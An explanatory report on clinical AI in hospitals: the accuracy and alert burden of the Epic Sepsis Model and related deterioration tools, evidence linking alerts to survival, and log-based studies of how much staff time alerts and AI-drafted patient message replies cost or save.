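Wong and colleagues tested version 2 in live use on 227,091 visits to the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Georgia and MetroHealth in Ohio. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold at the score that caught 60% of its sepsis cases.

They also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC does not depend on how rare sepsis is, so a model can have an excellent AUROC and still produce mostly false alarms.

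| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, counting each stay once | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV, counting each stay once | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Number needed to evaluate, for sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| The same, within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| The same, at any time in the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
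| Median lead over clinicians, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Version 2 was better than version 1 on every measure at every site. Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and, with the thresholds set to catch the same share of cases, a PPV of 7% to 14%. A hospital on version 1 would evaluate roughly 7 to 14 flagged patients for each true case, compared with 4 to 8 on version 2. Many organisations still use version 1, and updating might nearly halve their checking work without causing them to miss more cases.

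Results also vary widely between hospitals. The alert threshold at which the model caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections that patients arrive with than those they catch in hospital. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, against 39% at Michigan. The Mass General Brigham results support this explanation. The AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where almost every patient has abnormal readings.

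An alert is most useful if it arrives before staff suspect sepsis. Wong and colleagues dated suspicion from the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a blood lactate test. Among patients whom the model correctly flagged, the alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order. Earlier research cited by Dutta and colleagues associates each hour's delay in treatment with 4% higher mortality, so even the shorter lead could matter if staff acted on it. But at Oregon, a quarter of the leads exceeded 42 hours, and an alert that early may well have been triggered by something else. Such an alert still counts as correct because the patient developed sepsis later in the same stay.

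Version 1 predicted sepsis poorly before treatment began. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors usually place when they already suspect an infection. Dutta and colleagues describe an earlier study in which its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers used only scores from before treatment. Doctors therefore probably learned nothing new from many of its accurate alerts. Version 2 lost little accuracy when Wong and colleagues made the same kind of comparison. At Mass General Brigham, its AUROC did not fall when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test. Some of version 2's apparent accuracy may therefore still come from data recorded after doctors already suspected sepsis.

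Whether an alert counts as false also depends on the definition of sepsis. The tests above mainly use Sepsis-3, which requires signs of both infection and organ damage. The PPV at Mass General Brigham was 11.4% under Sepsis-3, 6.8% under the definition American hospitals use for quality reporting, and 5.9% under one designed for public health surveillance.

Live alerts can also distort the count of false alarms. Researchers infer infection when staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to do both can look correct even if the patient has no infection. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though sepsis rates did not rise at their sites after the new model went live. Conversely, if an alert leads to treatment early enough to prevent organ damage, the patient never meets the definition of sepsis and the alert counts as a false alarm. Neither problem affects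 the two silent tests.

### Counting patients and counting predictions

Tuttle and colleagues also evaluated the Tufts scores every hour, starting two hours after admission. Each time, they took the patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight. With this method, the PPV fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alarms for each true one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

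The first reason for the gap is that hourly counting can count the same patient many times. Suppose the model flags ten patients, two of whom develop sepsis. Counted by patient, the PPV is 20%. Suppose also that those two have high scores for two hours before sepsis begins, and the other eight have high scores for six hours each. Counted by the hour, there are 4 true predictions and 48 false ones, and the PPV is below 8%. Patients who never develop sepsis can keep producing false alarms throughout their stay, while a patient with sepsis produces true ones only until it begins. The two-hour figure matches the median time from alert to sepsis at Tufts.

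Whether an alert counts as a false alarm also depends on how soon sepsis must follow it. If a patient has a high score on Monday and develops sepsis on Wednesday, the alert is correct if the deadline is the end of the stay, but a false alarm if the deadline is four hours. This is why the number needed to evaluate at Michigan falls from 69 to 8 as the deadline lengthens, although the scores are the same.

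Counting by patient can also make a model look better than it is. At Tufts, the researchers judged patients with sepsis by their highest score in the eight hours before it began, and everyone else by their highest score in the whole stay. They did not count alerts outside those eight hours in patients who later developed sepsis. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, which gave them little time to set off a false alarm, while the median stay for patients with sepsis was 6.8 days.

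The AUC of 0.62 may understate the model's performance at other hospitals. When Wong and colleagues judged each score separately, they found an AUC of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight. Their hospitals had trained the model on local patients, whereas Tufts tested the general version. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results. Sepsis is most common soon after arrival, so when all hours are pooled, a model does better simply by giving new arrivals higher scores. The hourly method probably removes most of that advantage.

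A hospital estimating its workload from alerts should count patients if the first alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, but count high scores if each one interrupts someone. Actual systems often fall in between. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports that a tool for detecting general deterioration, which Duke University Hospital introduced in May 2025, had sent 3,966 notifications about 1,437 hospital stays by the following April, or nearly three per stay. One charge nurse receives 8.7 notifications a day.

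### What silencing gains and what it can hide

Without silencing repeat alerts, a threshold could produce a large number of alerts. A ward of 30 patients receives 2,880 scores a day. In Wong and colleagues' data, 3% to 7% of scores not followed by sepsis within four hours were above the threshold. At 4%, the ward would have about 115 high scores a day. If six patients accounted for all of them, silencing each patient's alerts for eight hours after each alert would limit each patient to three alerts a day, or at most 18 for the ward.

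In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, silencing alerts for eight hours substantially reduced their number at all four sites, but most of the remaining alerts were false. The researchers still recommend silencing, along with team huddles or a quick screen by the bedside nurse to tell true alerts from false ones.

When Tuttle and colleagues applied the same eight-hour silence at Tufts, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, and that the silence then blocks a second alert when it would have been useful. The timing at Tufts makes this plausible. In the first two hours of a stay, 13.6% of predictions reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later, and 72% of sepsis cases began within the first twelve hours. An eight-hour silence that starts in the second hour therefore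 covers most of the period when sepsis is most likely to begin.

The two findings are compatible because one is about the number of alerts and the other is about how well the remaining alerts identify patients who are about to develop sepsis. The harm from silencing later alerts depends on what staff did after the first one, which a silent test cannot show. A second alert might have added little if the nurse examined the patient and kept a close watch, but if the nurse ruled out infection and moved on, nothing would prompt another look when the patient got worse. Silencing is therefore most dangerous after staff dismiss an alert, which is also when a second alert is most likely to seem a nuisance.

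A hospital could reduce the danger by shortening the silent period on the first day, or by ending it early if the score rises sharply. Neither study tested these options. A hospital could check whether its own silent period is safe by counting how many patients developed sepsis during it, and how many of those patients had an earlier alert that staff dismissed.

### Studies that link alerts to fewer deaths

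The study of COMPOSER at UC San Diego and several others found fewer deaths after hospitals introduced alerts, but none of the studies below tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model.

One of the largest recent studies examined another Epic product, the Deterioration Index, which predicts serious decline from any cause and also recalculates its scores every 15 minutes. Thomas Nahass and colleagues studied 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals. After the hospitals introduced automatic calls to their rapid response teams, the death rate among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. After adjustment for risk, the odds of death fell by 18%. The share of stays with a response-team call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.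 If the alerts caused both the drop in deaths and the rise in calls, there were fewer than three extra stays with a call for each death avoided, which seems a very good use of the teams' time.

But the researchers compared patients before and after the change, and the hospitals also trained their staff and raised awareness of deterioration. The researchers credit all of these measures together. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the hospital group first adjusted the system because it was oversensitive, and decided to send alerts to the response team instead of the bedside nurse or the attending doctor. A hospital that switched on the same tool without these steps might get more alerts and fewer benefits.

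*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) has a stronger design. It covers 9,938 patients at one academic hospital, where Deterioration Index alerts led nurses and doctors to review patients together. The researchers compared patients who scored just above the alert threshold with those who scored just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike apart from the alert, so the comparison comes closer to a randomised trial. The alerts were associated with a 10.4-percentage-point fall in the share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac or respiratory arrest.

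This result applies only to patients near the threshold, and the outcome is hard to interpret. A call to the response team counts here as a bad outcome, whereas in New Jersey the alerts were supposed to work by prompting extra calls. Some of the decrease may have occurred because the joint review replaced a formal call, rather than because fewer patients deteriorated.

A hospital group in Northwest London introduced a sepsis alert in phases, so clinicians saw the alerts for some patients while the system ran silently for others. Patients whose alerts were visible had 24% lower odds of death, Physician's Weekly (2019) reports. They were also 35% more likely to get timely antibiotics, according to Chief Healthcare Executive. The hospitals did not assign visible alerts at random, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the effect. The alert used fixed limits rather than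 AI. These included a temperature above 38.3°C and a heart rate above 95, according to *Evaluating a digital sepsis alert in a multi-site hospital*, a presentation by Honeyford, Costelloe and colleagues. The study is therefore evidence about the effects of sepsis alerts, but not about machine learning.

A later study of several English hospital trusts, *Digital innovation in healthcare* (Honeyford, Timney and colleagues, 2025), found a less consistent benefit. It used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend in deaths forward and compares it with what happened after the change. Before adjustment, the odds of death among patients with serious infections were 5% to 12% lower after each of three trusts introduced sepsis screening, which one of them did on paper. After adjustment for earlier trends and differences between patients, only one trust had a significant fall, and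 its alert used the same algorithm as the one in the London study. The article's text gives that fall as 14%, but its results table implies 17%. Deaths from stomach bleeding, which a sepsis alert should not affect, did not fall, so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation. A one-page summary by ARC Northwest London presents the 14% fall in deaths and the 35% rise in prompt antibiotics as results of one evaluation, but they seem to come from these two studies.

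The project's final report, *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, 2026), suggests that results vary because staff made better use of alerts on general wards than in intensive care, and in hospitals with an emergency outreach team on duty day and night. That fits the New Jersey results, where the alerts went straight to such a team.

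*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. Studies like these can overstate the benefit if alerts change which patients get a sepsis diagnosis. Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis patients a year, of whom 15 die. Alerts then lead staff to diagnose another 50 patients with milder sepsis, of whom one dies. The death rate falls from 15% to under 11%, even though the alerts saved no one. At the English trusts, recorded sepsis rose when screening began, and the share of sepsis patients who died fell. Honeyford and colleagues avoided this problem by following everyone with a serious infection.

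Only one study has linked the Epic Sepsis Model to better survival. It compared patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts from the original model, and found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after the change. Dutta and colleagues object that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, which are especially sensitive to changes in diagnosis, so the true effect was probably smaller.

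### Staff time missing from the results

Neither accuracy tests, which count alerts, nor outcome studies, which count deaths and transfers, measure how long staff spend on a false alarm. That time can range from the seconds needed to close a pop-up to the length of a full bedside assessment, and the total staff time depends heavily on it. If each check took ten minutes, checking the 140 patients flagged in every 1,000 stays at Tufts would take about 23 hours, or 70 minutes for each true case. If staff had to check every high score separately, they would spend more than four hours for each true case.

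Economic studies can also leave out the cost of responding to false alarms. In *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, Lee, Won and colleagues (2026) modelled the cost of an AI tool that predicts deaths in Korean intensive care units. They assumed clinicians would reassess the patient after a false alarm, but assigned no separate cost to that reassessment or to any chart review or tests. In their model, the tool cost about $6,200 for each additional year of life in good health, below Korea's usual limit of about $29,600. Some of the researchers work for the tool's developer, which also supplied the price estimate of about $890 per admission.

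The omission might not change the conclusion. In the model, the tool would remain worth buying until its cost reached about $4,840 per admission, which leaves nearly $4,000 for staff time and any other omitted costs. But this assumes that a correct alert reduces the patient's risk of death by 15%, a figure that Lee and colleagues took from research on specialist staffing and remote monitoring. If the reduction were 5%, the margin would shrink to roughly $700. A unit with many false alarms per patient could plausibly use up much of that.

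Few studies of AI in health care measure its effect on work. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, reviewed 275 publications and found only 13 (4.7%) with workflow measures, such as how often staff accept alerts or how long they take to act. The true share may be higher, because the reviewers worked mainly from titles and abstracts, and 169 of the publications were themselves reviews. Even if all 13 were among the 106 original studies, they would be only 12% of those.

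The English alert project set out to study staff activity as well as patients, according to *Prevalence of electronic screening for sepsis in National Health Service acute hospitals*. It analysed patient deaths across hundreds of thousands of admissions. To study staff, it relied on interviews with 22 professionals and 12 observation sessions, which can show how an alert fits into a shift but not how many hours it takes up across a hospital.

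## Computer logs of time spent on warnings and AI-drafted replies

Hospital record systems log what staff do on screen, so researchers can time thousands of people without observing them in person. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* describes two kinds of log. An access log lists who opened the record, when, and which part they looked at. An audit log lists what they did there, such as reviewing or changing data. Hospitals have kept both mainly for security, but researchers can also use the time between two entries as a measure of work.

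Suppose a doctor selects a patient's message at 10:02:00, clicks to begin a reply at 10:02:31 and sends it at 10:03:36. A researcher would record 31 seconds of reading and 65 seconds of writing. But the doctor may have spent part of the 31 seconds thinking, talking to a colleague or taking a phone call, so the log can overstate reading time. It can also understate it, because the clock usually starts when the doctor last selected the message. A doctor who reads the message, searches the patient's chart and then selects the message again may seem to have read it very quickly.

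Logs also miss work away from the computer, such as a bedside check, and the time people need to refocus after an interruption. They are therefore much better evidence of how long something stayed on a screen than of how much work it caused.

### Pop-ups that close within three seconds

In *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019) measured how long each of 1.2 million pop-up alerts stayed open before a doctor, physician assistant or nurse practitioner closed it. The study covered the 75 most common types of pop-up at Duke University's hospitals and clinics over 17 months from June 2015. These were older, rule-based alerts. Some warned of danger, such as a blood thinner ordered for a patient with an epidural in place, but most of those that appeared concerned missing data, paperwork or forgotten tasks.

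Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under three seconds. The median clinician saw 12 alerts a month. Median viewing time was 49 seconds a month for inpatient alerts and 28 seconds for outpatient alerts. The 5% of clinicians with the heaviest alert load saw 41% of all alerts, about 169 a month each, and spent an average of 13 minutes a month on them.

Across the whole organisation, clinicians spent about 96 hours a month looking at these pop-ups. (A later paper, *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, puts the inpatient share at about 71 hours, but the original figures give 59. The higher number seems to come from assuming that inpatient alerts stay open as long as outpatient ones.)

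Most doctors at Duke did not lose hours to reading and closing pop-ups of this kind, which refutes one version of the claim that alerts waste time. Elias and colleagues conclude that alert fatigue probably comes from the interruption rather than from the time alerts take, but they inferred this by elimination because their data don't measure the effects of interruptions.

If clinicians needed another 30 seconds to get back into their original task after each pop-up, the median clinician would lose about six more minutes a month, which is still very little. One of the busiest 5% would lose about 85 more minutes, which is enough to notice. Interruption therefore seems a plausible explanation for the heaviest users but a weak one for everyone else, unless the main harm comes from mistakes. Elias and colleagues cite earlier research linking interruptions to orders placed for the wrong patient,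 and correcting one such mistake could take longer than closing a year's worth of pop-ups.

The study also excluded warnings about drug interactions and duplicate drugs, which are among the alerts people complain about most, because the system could not time them accurately. It did not cover ordinary nurses, who receive many of the newer AI alerts about sepsis, and it did not measure anything clinicians did after closing the pop-up.

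### Work that starts after the click

A study of hospital pharmacists shows how large that last omission can be. In *Development, Validation, and Assessment of Clinical Impact of Real-time Alerts*, a pharmacist followed up alerts about patients who had more than one as-needed opioid order for the same purpose. Assessing the alert and documenting the result took about 5 minutes if no change was needed, 7 if the pharmacist cancelled an order, 14 if an order needed more complicated changes, and 21 if the pharmacist had to contact a nurse or prescriber. These are estimates from only 60 patients, but even the shortest is more than 100 times the 2.4 seconds that the median inpatient alert stayed open at Duke.

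The pharmacist's time was mostly well spent, since 77% of the patients needed at least one change to their medicines. A log that recorded only the closing of an alert would miss most of this useful work and most of any pointless searching, and would not distinguish between the two.

Postponing an alert doesn't always save time. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* used logs from cancer clinics where one pop-up asked staff to record whether a patient smoked and another prompted them to offer help with quitting. Completing the first took an average of 53 seconds per visit, while postponing it took 52. Postponing the second took longer than completing it (67 seconds vs. 50). Postponed alerts also came back, and the smoking question appeared an average of 2.7 times for each time someone completed it, and 12.7 times at one clinic.

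### What counts as alert fatigue

Logs can show that people close an alert faster than they used to, but this may be because they have stopped reading it or because they have learned its contents. When Duke introduced a pop-up about uncontrolled blood pressure, clinicians at first kept it open for a median of 10 seconds. The median fell to 6 seconds in the third month and stayed there. Elias and colleagues describe this as clinicians getting used to the alert, which fits either explanation.

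The wider research on alert fatigue contains little evidence about time. Of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined, only one reported how long it took to process an alert. Twelve reported how many alerts fired, ten reported how often clinicians overrode them, and three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues found a working definition of alert fatigue in only one systematic review, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in.

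Counting overrides can also lead a hospital to the wrong remedy. Ray and colleagues discuss a study in which drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides, although clinicians overrode some other types more often. This uneven pattern is evidence against general fatigue as the cause. The clinicians may have underestimated the danger of drug interactions. If so, clearer warnings about severity would help more than fewer warnings.

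Ray and colleagues propose a measure based on appropriate responses. It would count the fall from 10 seconds to 6 at Duke as fatigue only if clinicians also began choosing worse responses, after allowing for other causes such as a seasonal rise in workload. They describe the measure as hypothetical, and it needs testing. It would also be expensive, because someone has to review patients' records to decide which responses were right.

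Researchers have also timed work done with AI that flags suspected findings on medical images. In *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*, Wenderott and colleagues (2024) reviewed 48 studies of AI in real clinical use. Of the 33 that measured how long tasks took, 67% reported a reduction, but when the reviewers pooled results from 12 of the studies in three separate analyses, they found no significant effect. Differences in what the tools do may explain some of the disagreement. A second opinion that a radiologist reads after examining the scan adds a step, while a flag that moves urgent scans up the list can shorten a patient's wait without making any scan quicker to read.

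### More reading, slightly less writing

Replies to patients are easier to study with computer logs than alerts are, because a reply has a clear start and end and the clinician does much of the work on screen. Researchers studied a tool built into Epic's record system at UC San Diego, Stanford and a Dutch hospital in Groningen. The tool sends the patient's message and some details from the record to a large language model, which drafts a reply, usually within about a minute. The clinician can start from this draft or from a blank page.

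Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) used the strongest design, in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*. In summer 2023, they recruited 52 primary care doctors at UC San Diego and randomly assigned 25 to get drafts immediately and 27 to get them three weeks later. They also compared these doctors with 70 others who had not volunteered. The study covers about 10,700 replies and does not name the model that wrote the drafts.

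With drafts available, doctors took 21.8% longer to read messages before starting a reply. Writing time fell by 5.9%, which could be due to chance, and replies became 17.9% longer. For a doctor with typical times before the change (26 seconds of reading and 70 of writing), this means about six more seconds of reading and perhaps four fewer of writing. The study was designed to detect a 20% reduction in time, so a smaller saving in writing time is still possible.

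These figures measure the effect of offering drafts, whether or not the doctor used them. Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest that the extra reading time may come from reading the draft as well as the message, and perhaps from checking for invented facts. In one of their examples, a doctor read a 103-word draft and still had to write most of the reply. The patient had written about elbow pain, and the draft raised the possibility of an X-ray or physical therapy. The doctor thought an X-ray was unlikely to show much without a recent injury, and wanted to examine the patient first. The doctor kept only the draft's first sentence, about the patient's knee, and sent a 59-word reply.

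The Dutch study *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes replies that used a draft by OpenAI's GPT-4 from those that did not. It followed 100 clinicians in 14 specialties from March to June 2024. Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies. But in more than half of those, less than 10% of the final wording matched the draft, so only about a quarter of all replies kept a meaningful part of one.

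| How the clinician wrote the reply | Replies | Reading | Writing | Total | Words sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s | 34 |
| From a draft, with under 10% matching | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s | 37 |
| From a draft, with 10% or more matching | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s | 54 |
| – short replies | 53 | 56 s | 43 s | 117 s | 35 |
| – medium replies | 117 | 53 s | 74 s | 144 s | 53 |
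| – long replies | 57 | 55 s | 145 s | 198 s | 91 |

Clinicians who kept part of a draft spent 14 seconds less writing than those who started from a blank page, but 19 seconds more reading. The total time was nearly the same (153 seconds vs. 157). All the figures are medians, so the reading and writing times do not add up to the total.

However, the replies that used drafts were much longer. Short replies written from a draft were about the same length as replies from a blank page and took 40 seconds less. This suggests that drafts saved time for a reply of a given length, but clinicians used up that time by sending longer replies. Some patients may appreciate a fuller answer, in which case the time wasn't wasted. But clinicians chose when to use a draft, and probably did so more often for easy messages, so the drafts may not account for all of the 40 seconds.

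The measure of matching words is also crude. On a second measure, drafts in the group with less than 10% matching still shared 58% of their words with the final reply. Some of those clinicians may have rewritten the draft heavily, and others may have clicked the wrong button and then deleted it. The Dutch drafts were also unusually limited because the hospital, to comply with European medical device rules, instructed the model not to give medical advice, which many patients were presumably asking for.

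Use of the drafts varied widely between specialties. Neurologists started from the draft in 95% of their replies and oncologists in 21%, although the model was given the same instructions for every specialty. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues did not ask clinicians why they did or did not use the drafts.

The study excluded the 4% of messages with more than ten minutes of reading and the 4% with more than six minutes of writing, on the grounds that the clinician had probably been interrupted or was doing something else. These exclusions make the estimate of typical time more accurate. But in a few of those cases the clinician may have been struggling with a bad draft, and rare long repairs matter most in Bartolucci and Vivo's queue model. A log study that excludes them can't show whether AI drafts lengthen waits as the model predicts.

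### Feeling less strained without being faster

A Stanford pilot produced the clearest disagreement between logs and surveys. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied 162 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other clinicians during five weeks of July and August 2023, when GPT-4 wrote the draft replies. The researchers compared these weeks with the five weeks before, without a control group.

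The average clinician started from the AI draft in 20% of replies for which one was available. Across all such replies, the rate was about 14%, because clinicians who wrote more replies tended to use drafts less. The average time per reply rose by 12 seconds, from over four minutes, but a change of this size could easily have occurred by chance. Low use made any saving hard to detect. If each draft used had saved 30 seconds, the average time per reply at 20% use would have fallen by only six seconds.

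Yet the 73 people who answered surveys before and after the pilot reported less strain. Their average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 on a scale of 0 to 100, and their score for work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale of 0 to 4. Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may be less tiring than writing even if it takes as long. One clinician said the tool did the "translation" from medical thinking into language for patients, work the clinician had never noticed doing.

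That is plausible, but the survey is weak evidence for it. Fewer than half of the participants answered both times, and those who liked the tool may have been more willing to answer twice. People also tend to feel better about a new tool while researchers are watching. The drop in workload also seems large for drafts that most clinicians ignored most of the time, which suggests that something else contributed.

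Some of the groups that liked the tool most did not work faster with it. The primary care pharmacists used drafts for 44% of their replies and rated the tool highest for saving time, but their logged time per reply rose by an average of 54 seconds. The primary care nurses gave it the worst ratings, although their replies took 28 seconds less. Each group had at most eight people, so these differences may be due to chance. Still, they are a reason not to treat a clinician's impression of time saved as a measurement.

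*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025, most of which used simulated or anonymised messages rather than live ones. In the live pilots, clinicians used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

### The cost of drafts that nobody uses

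The most favourable log result comes from New York. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) covers 75 health professionals from October 2023 to August 2024. They started from the AI draft in 19.4% of cases, and the share rose from 12% to about 20% as the hospital improved its instructions to the model. Replies that began with a draft took a median of 331 seconds, 24 seconds (about 7%) less than the 355 for replies written from scratch, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

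The comparison isn't randomised. As in the Dutch comparison, clinicians may use drafts mainly for simple questions, which they would have answered more quickly anyway. If so, the true saving could be smaller than 7%, or there could be none.

The other drafts are a more serious problem. The system wrote one for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports an estimate by Mandal and colleagues that reading an unused draft adds 135% to the time it takes to read the patient's message alone. If the message takes 20 seconds, the draft would add another 27. But the estimate applies only when someone reads the draft, and the logs can't show how often that happens. Clinicians may skip the draft when they can see at once that a message needs no answer.

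Even a brief look at each unused draft could cancel the time saved, though. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive and 200 get a reply. If the 19.4% refers to replies, clinicians start from a draft in about 39 of them, which saves about 16 minutes at 24 seconds each. Looking at the other 961 drafts for one second each would cancel that saving. If clinicians looked only at drafts for messages they were going to answer, the saving would disappear if they spent nearly six seconds on each of the 161 unused ones.

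TechTarget reports that Mandal and colleagues also observed that drafts allowed support staff to handle more messages that would otherwise have gone to doctors and other senior clinicians. This could be a benefit because senior clinicians are often the bottleneck, but a comparison of time per reply would not measure it.

### Counting edits instead of minutes

In July 2026, several news reports said that doctors take longer to correct AI drafts than to write replies themselves, but the reports trace back to a Dartmouth College study that did not time any clinicians. One of them, ICT&health's *When AI creates more work than it saves* (2026), says that correcting drafts takes longer "in many cases".

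Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written separately. A second AI model went through each clinician's reply one sentence at a time and looked for content in the draft that the clinician would not need to rewrite. Any it found counted as an expected match (M). If it found none, the clinician would have to add the sentence, which counted as an expected addition (A). Draft content still unmatched at the end counted as expected deletions (D).

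In the example below, a patient on a drug for acid reflux writes about constant nausea. The example combines sentences from the paper, an incident from Dartmouth's press release, and two invented sentences.

| Content | In the draft | In the clinician's reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy about the nausea | Yes | Yes | Match |
| A question about recent changes in diet | Yes | Yes | Match |
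| The drug may require some adjustment in diet | Yes | No | Deletion |
| Nausea often settles by itself | Yes | No | Deletion |
| Book an appointment if it continues | Yes | No | Deletion |
| Is there any chance that you are pregnant? | No | Yes | Addition |

Of the five sentences in the draft, two are useful, so its precision is 40%. It covers two of the three sentences that the clinician wanted, so its recall is 67%. The study combines the two into a single score:

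F1 = 2M / (2M + A + D) = 4 / (4 + 1 + 3) = 50%

Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the score as the expected reduction in editing, if additions and deletions take equal effort. The baseline for that reduction is deleting the entire draft and then writing the entire reply. In the example, the baseline is eight changes (five deletions and three additions), and using the draft takes four (three deletions and one addition). A clinician who started from a blank page would only have to write three sentences. The draft therefore saves time only if reading five sentences and deleting three is quicker than writing the two that the clinician keeps.

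The best model in the study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra guidance on what clinicians' replies contain, had a precision of 20%, a recall of 43% and an F1 score of 26%. For a reply of five sentences, the draft would contain about two of them, and the clinician would write the other three and delete eight or nine unneeded ones. This could still be faster than writing the whole reply, since deleting a paragraph takes one keystroke, but only if the clinician can quickly see which parts are useful.

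A low score doesn't necessarily mean a bad draft. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the average score was 24%, slightly below Gemini's. Clinicians' replies differ so much that even a competent colleague's draft would need heavy editing if every difference required a change. The score probably overstates how much editing would happen on an ordinary day, because a busy doctor will often send a good sentence they would not have written themselves, and because for most of the test messages the researchers paid clinicians to write the reply they would give with unlimited time.

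The measure also treats all changes as equal. Adding the question about pregnancy counts the same as deleting a remark about booking an appointment, although the question could change the patient's care. The drafts most often lacked questions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three smaller models without extra guidance did so in only 2%. These models gave a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. If a clinician sends a draft without the necessary question, the patient may have to write again, but a log that times each reply separately would still record a quick answer.

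Dartmouth's press release *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warns that correcting a draft could take a doctor longer than writing the reply unaided. It also says that future work will study how much time doctors spend on editing. The researchers tested the drafts on 700 messages, and nearly all of the 146,000 conversations that the release emphasises were training data. According to the paper, the hospital network did not allow the models to draft replies to live messages. The study provides useful evidence about how drafts differ from what clinicians write, but it does not establish whether editing a draft is faster than writing a reply.

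### When a draft saves time

For a clinic as a whole, the first thing that matters is how often clinicians use the drafts. Let u be the share of drafts that they use, s the time that each of these saves, and r the time it takes to read or dismiss an unused one. The tool saves time overall if

us > (1 − u)r

At a use rate of 20%, as at Stanford and in New York, drafts save time overall only if each used draft saves more than four times as long as an unused one takes to read. At 50%, a used draft only has to save more time than an unused one takes. If a used draft saves 40 seconds, as the Dutch comparison suggests for short replies, and an unused one takes 10 seconds to read, the tool breaks even at 20% use. If an unused draft takes 19 seconds, the extra reading time in the Dutch study, the use rate has to exceed about 32%.

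Longer drafts take more time to read, whether or not the clinician uses them. At 240 words a minute, a 34-word draft takes about 9 seconds and a 100-word draft takes 25. A long draft also tends to lead to a long reply. One clinician at Stanford described a refill request that would usually get a short sentence in reply, but the draft was almost a whole letter. A draft can save hardly any writing on a message like that. A long draft could be worth reading if the reply has to be long anyway and most of the draft is right.

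The amount of editing a draft needs probably matters too, though nobody has measured the point at which editing becomes slower than writing. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the Dartmouth researchers, guesses that a draft brings a substantial benefit only if clinicians edit less than 30% of it, and that editing 75% may take longer than starting again. He says colleagues report saving about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. A poor draft seems to add fairly little time. In the Dutch logs, clinicians who started from a draft and kept almost none of it took 171 seconds, compared with 157 when starting from a blank page, and the difference may be due to chance. Clinicians can delete a draft once they see it is bad, so most of the lost time is spent checking it.

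How well a doctor knows the patient may also matter. A San Diego doctor reported using drafts most when covering for colleagues, because replies to less familiar patients needed less tailoring. Another doctor worried about "inaccuracies that I may miss due to busy workload". None of these log studies measured how many errors reached patients, so clinicians may have saved some of the time by checking less.

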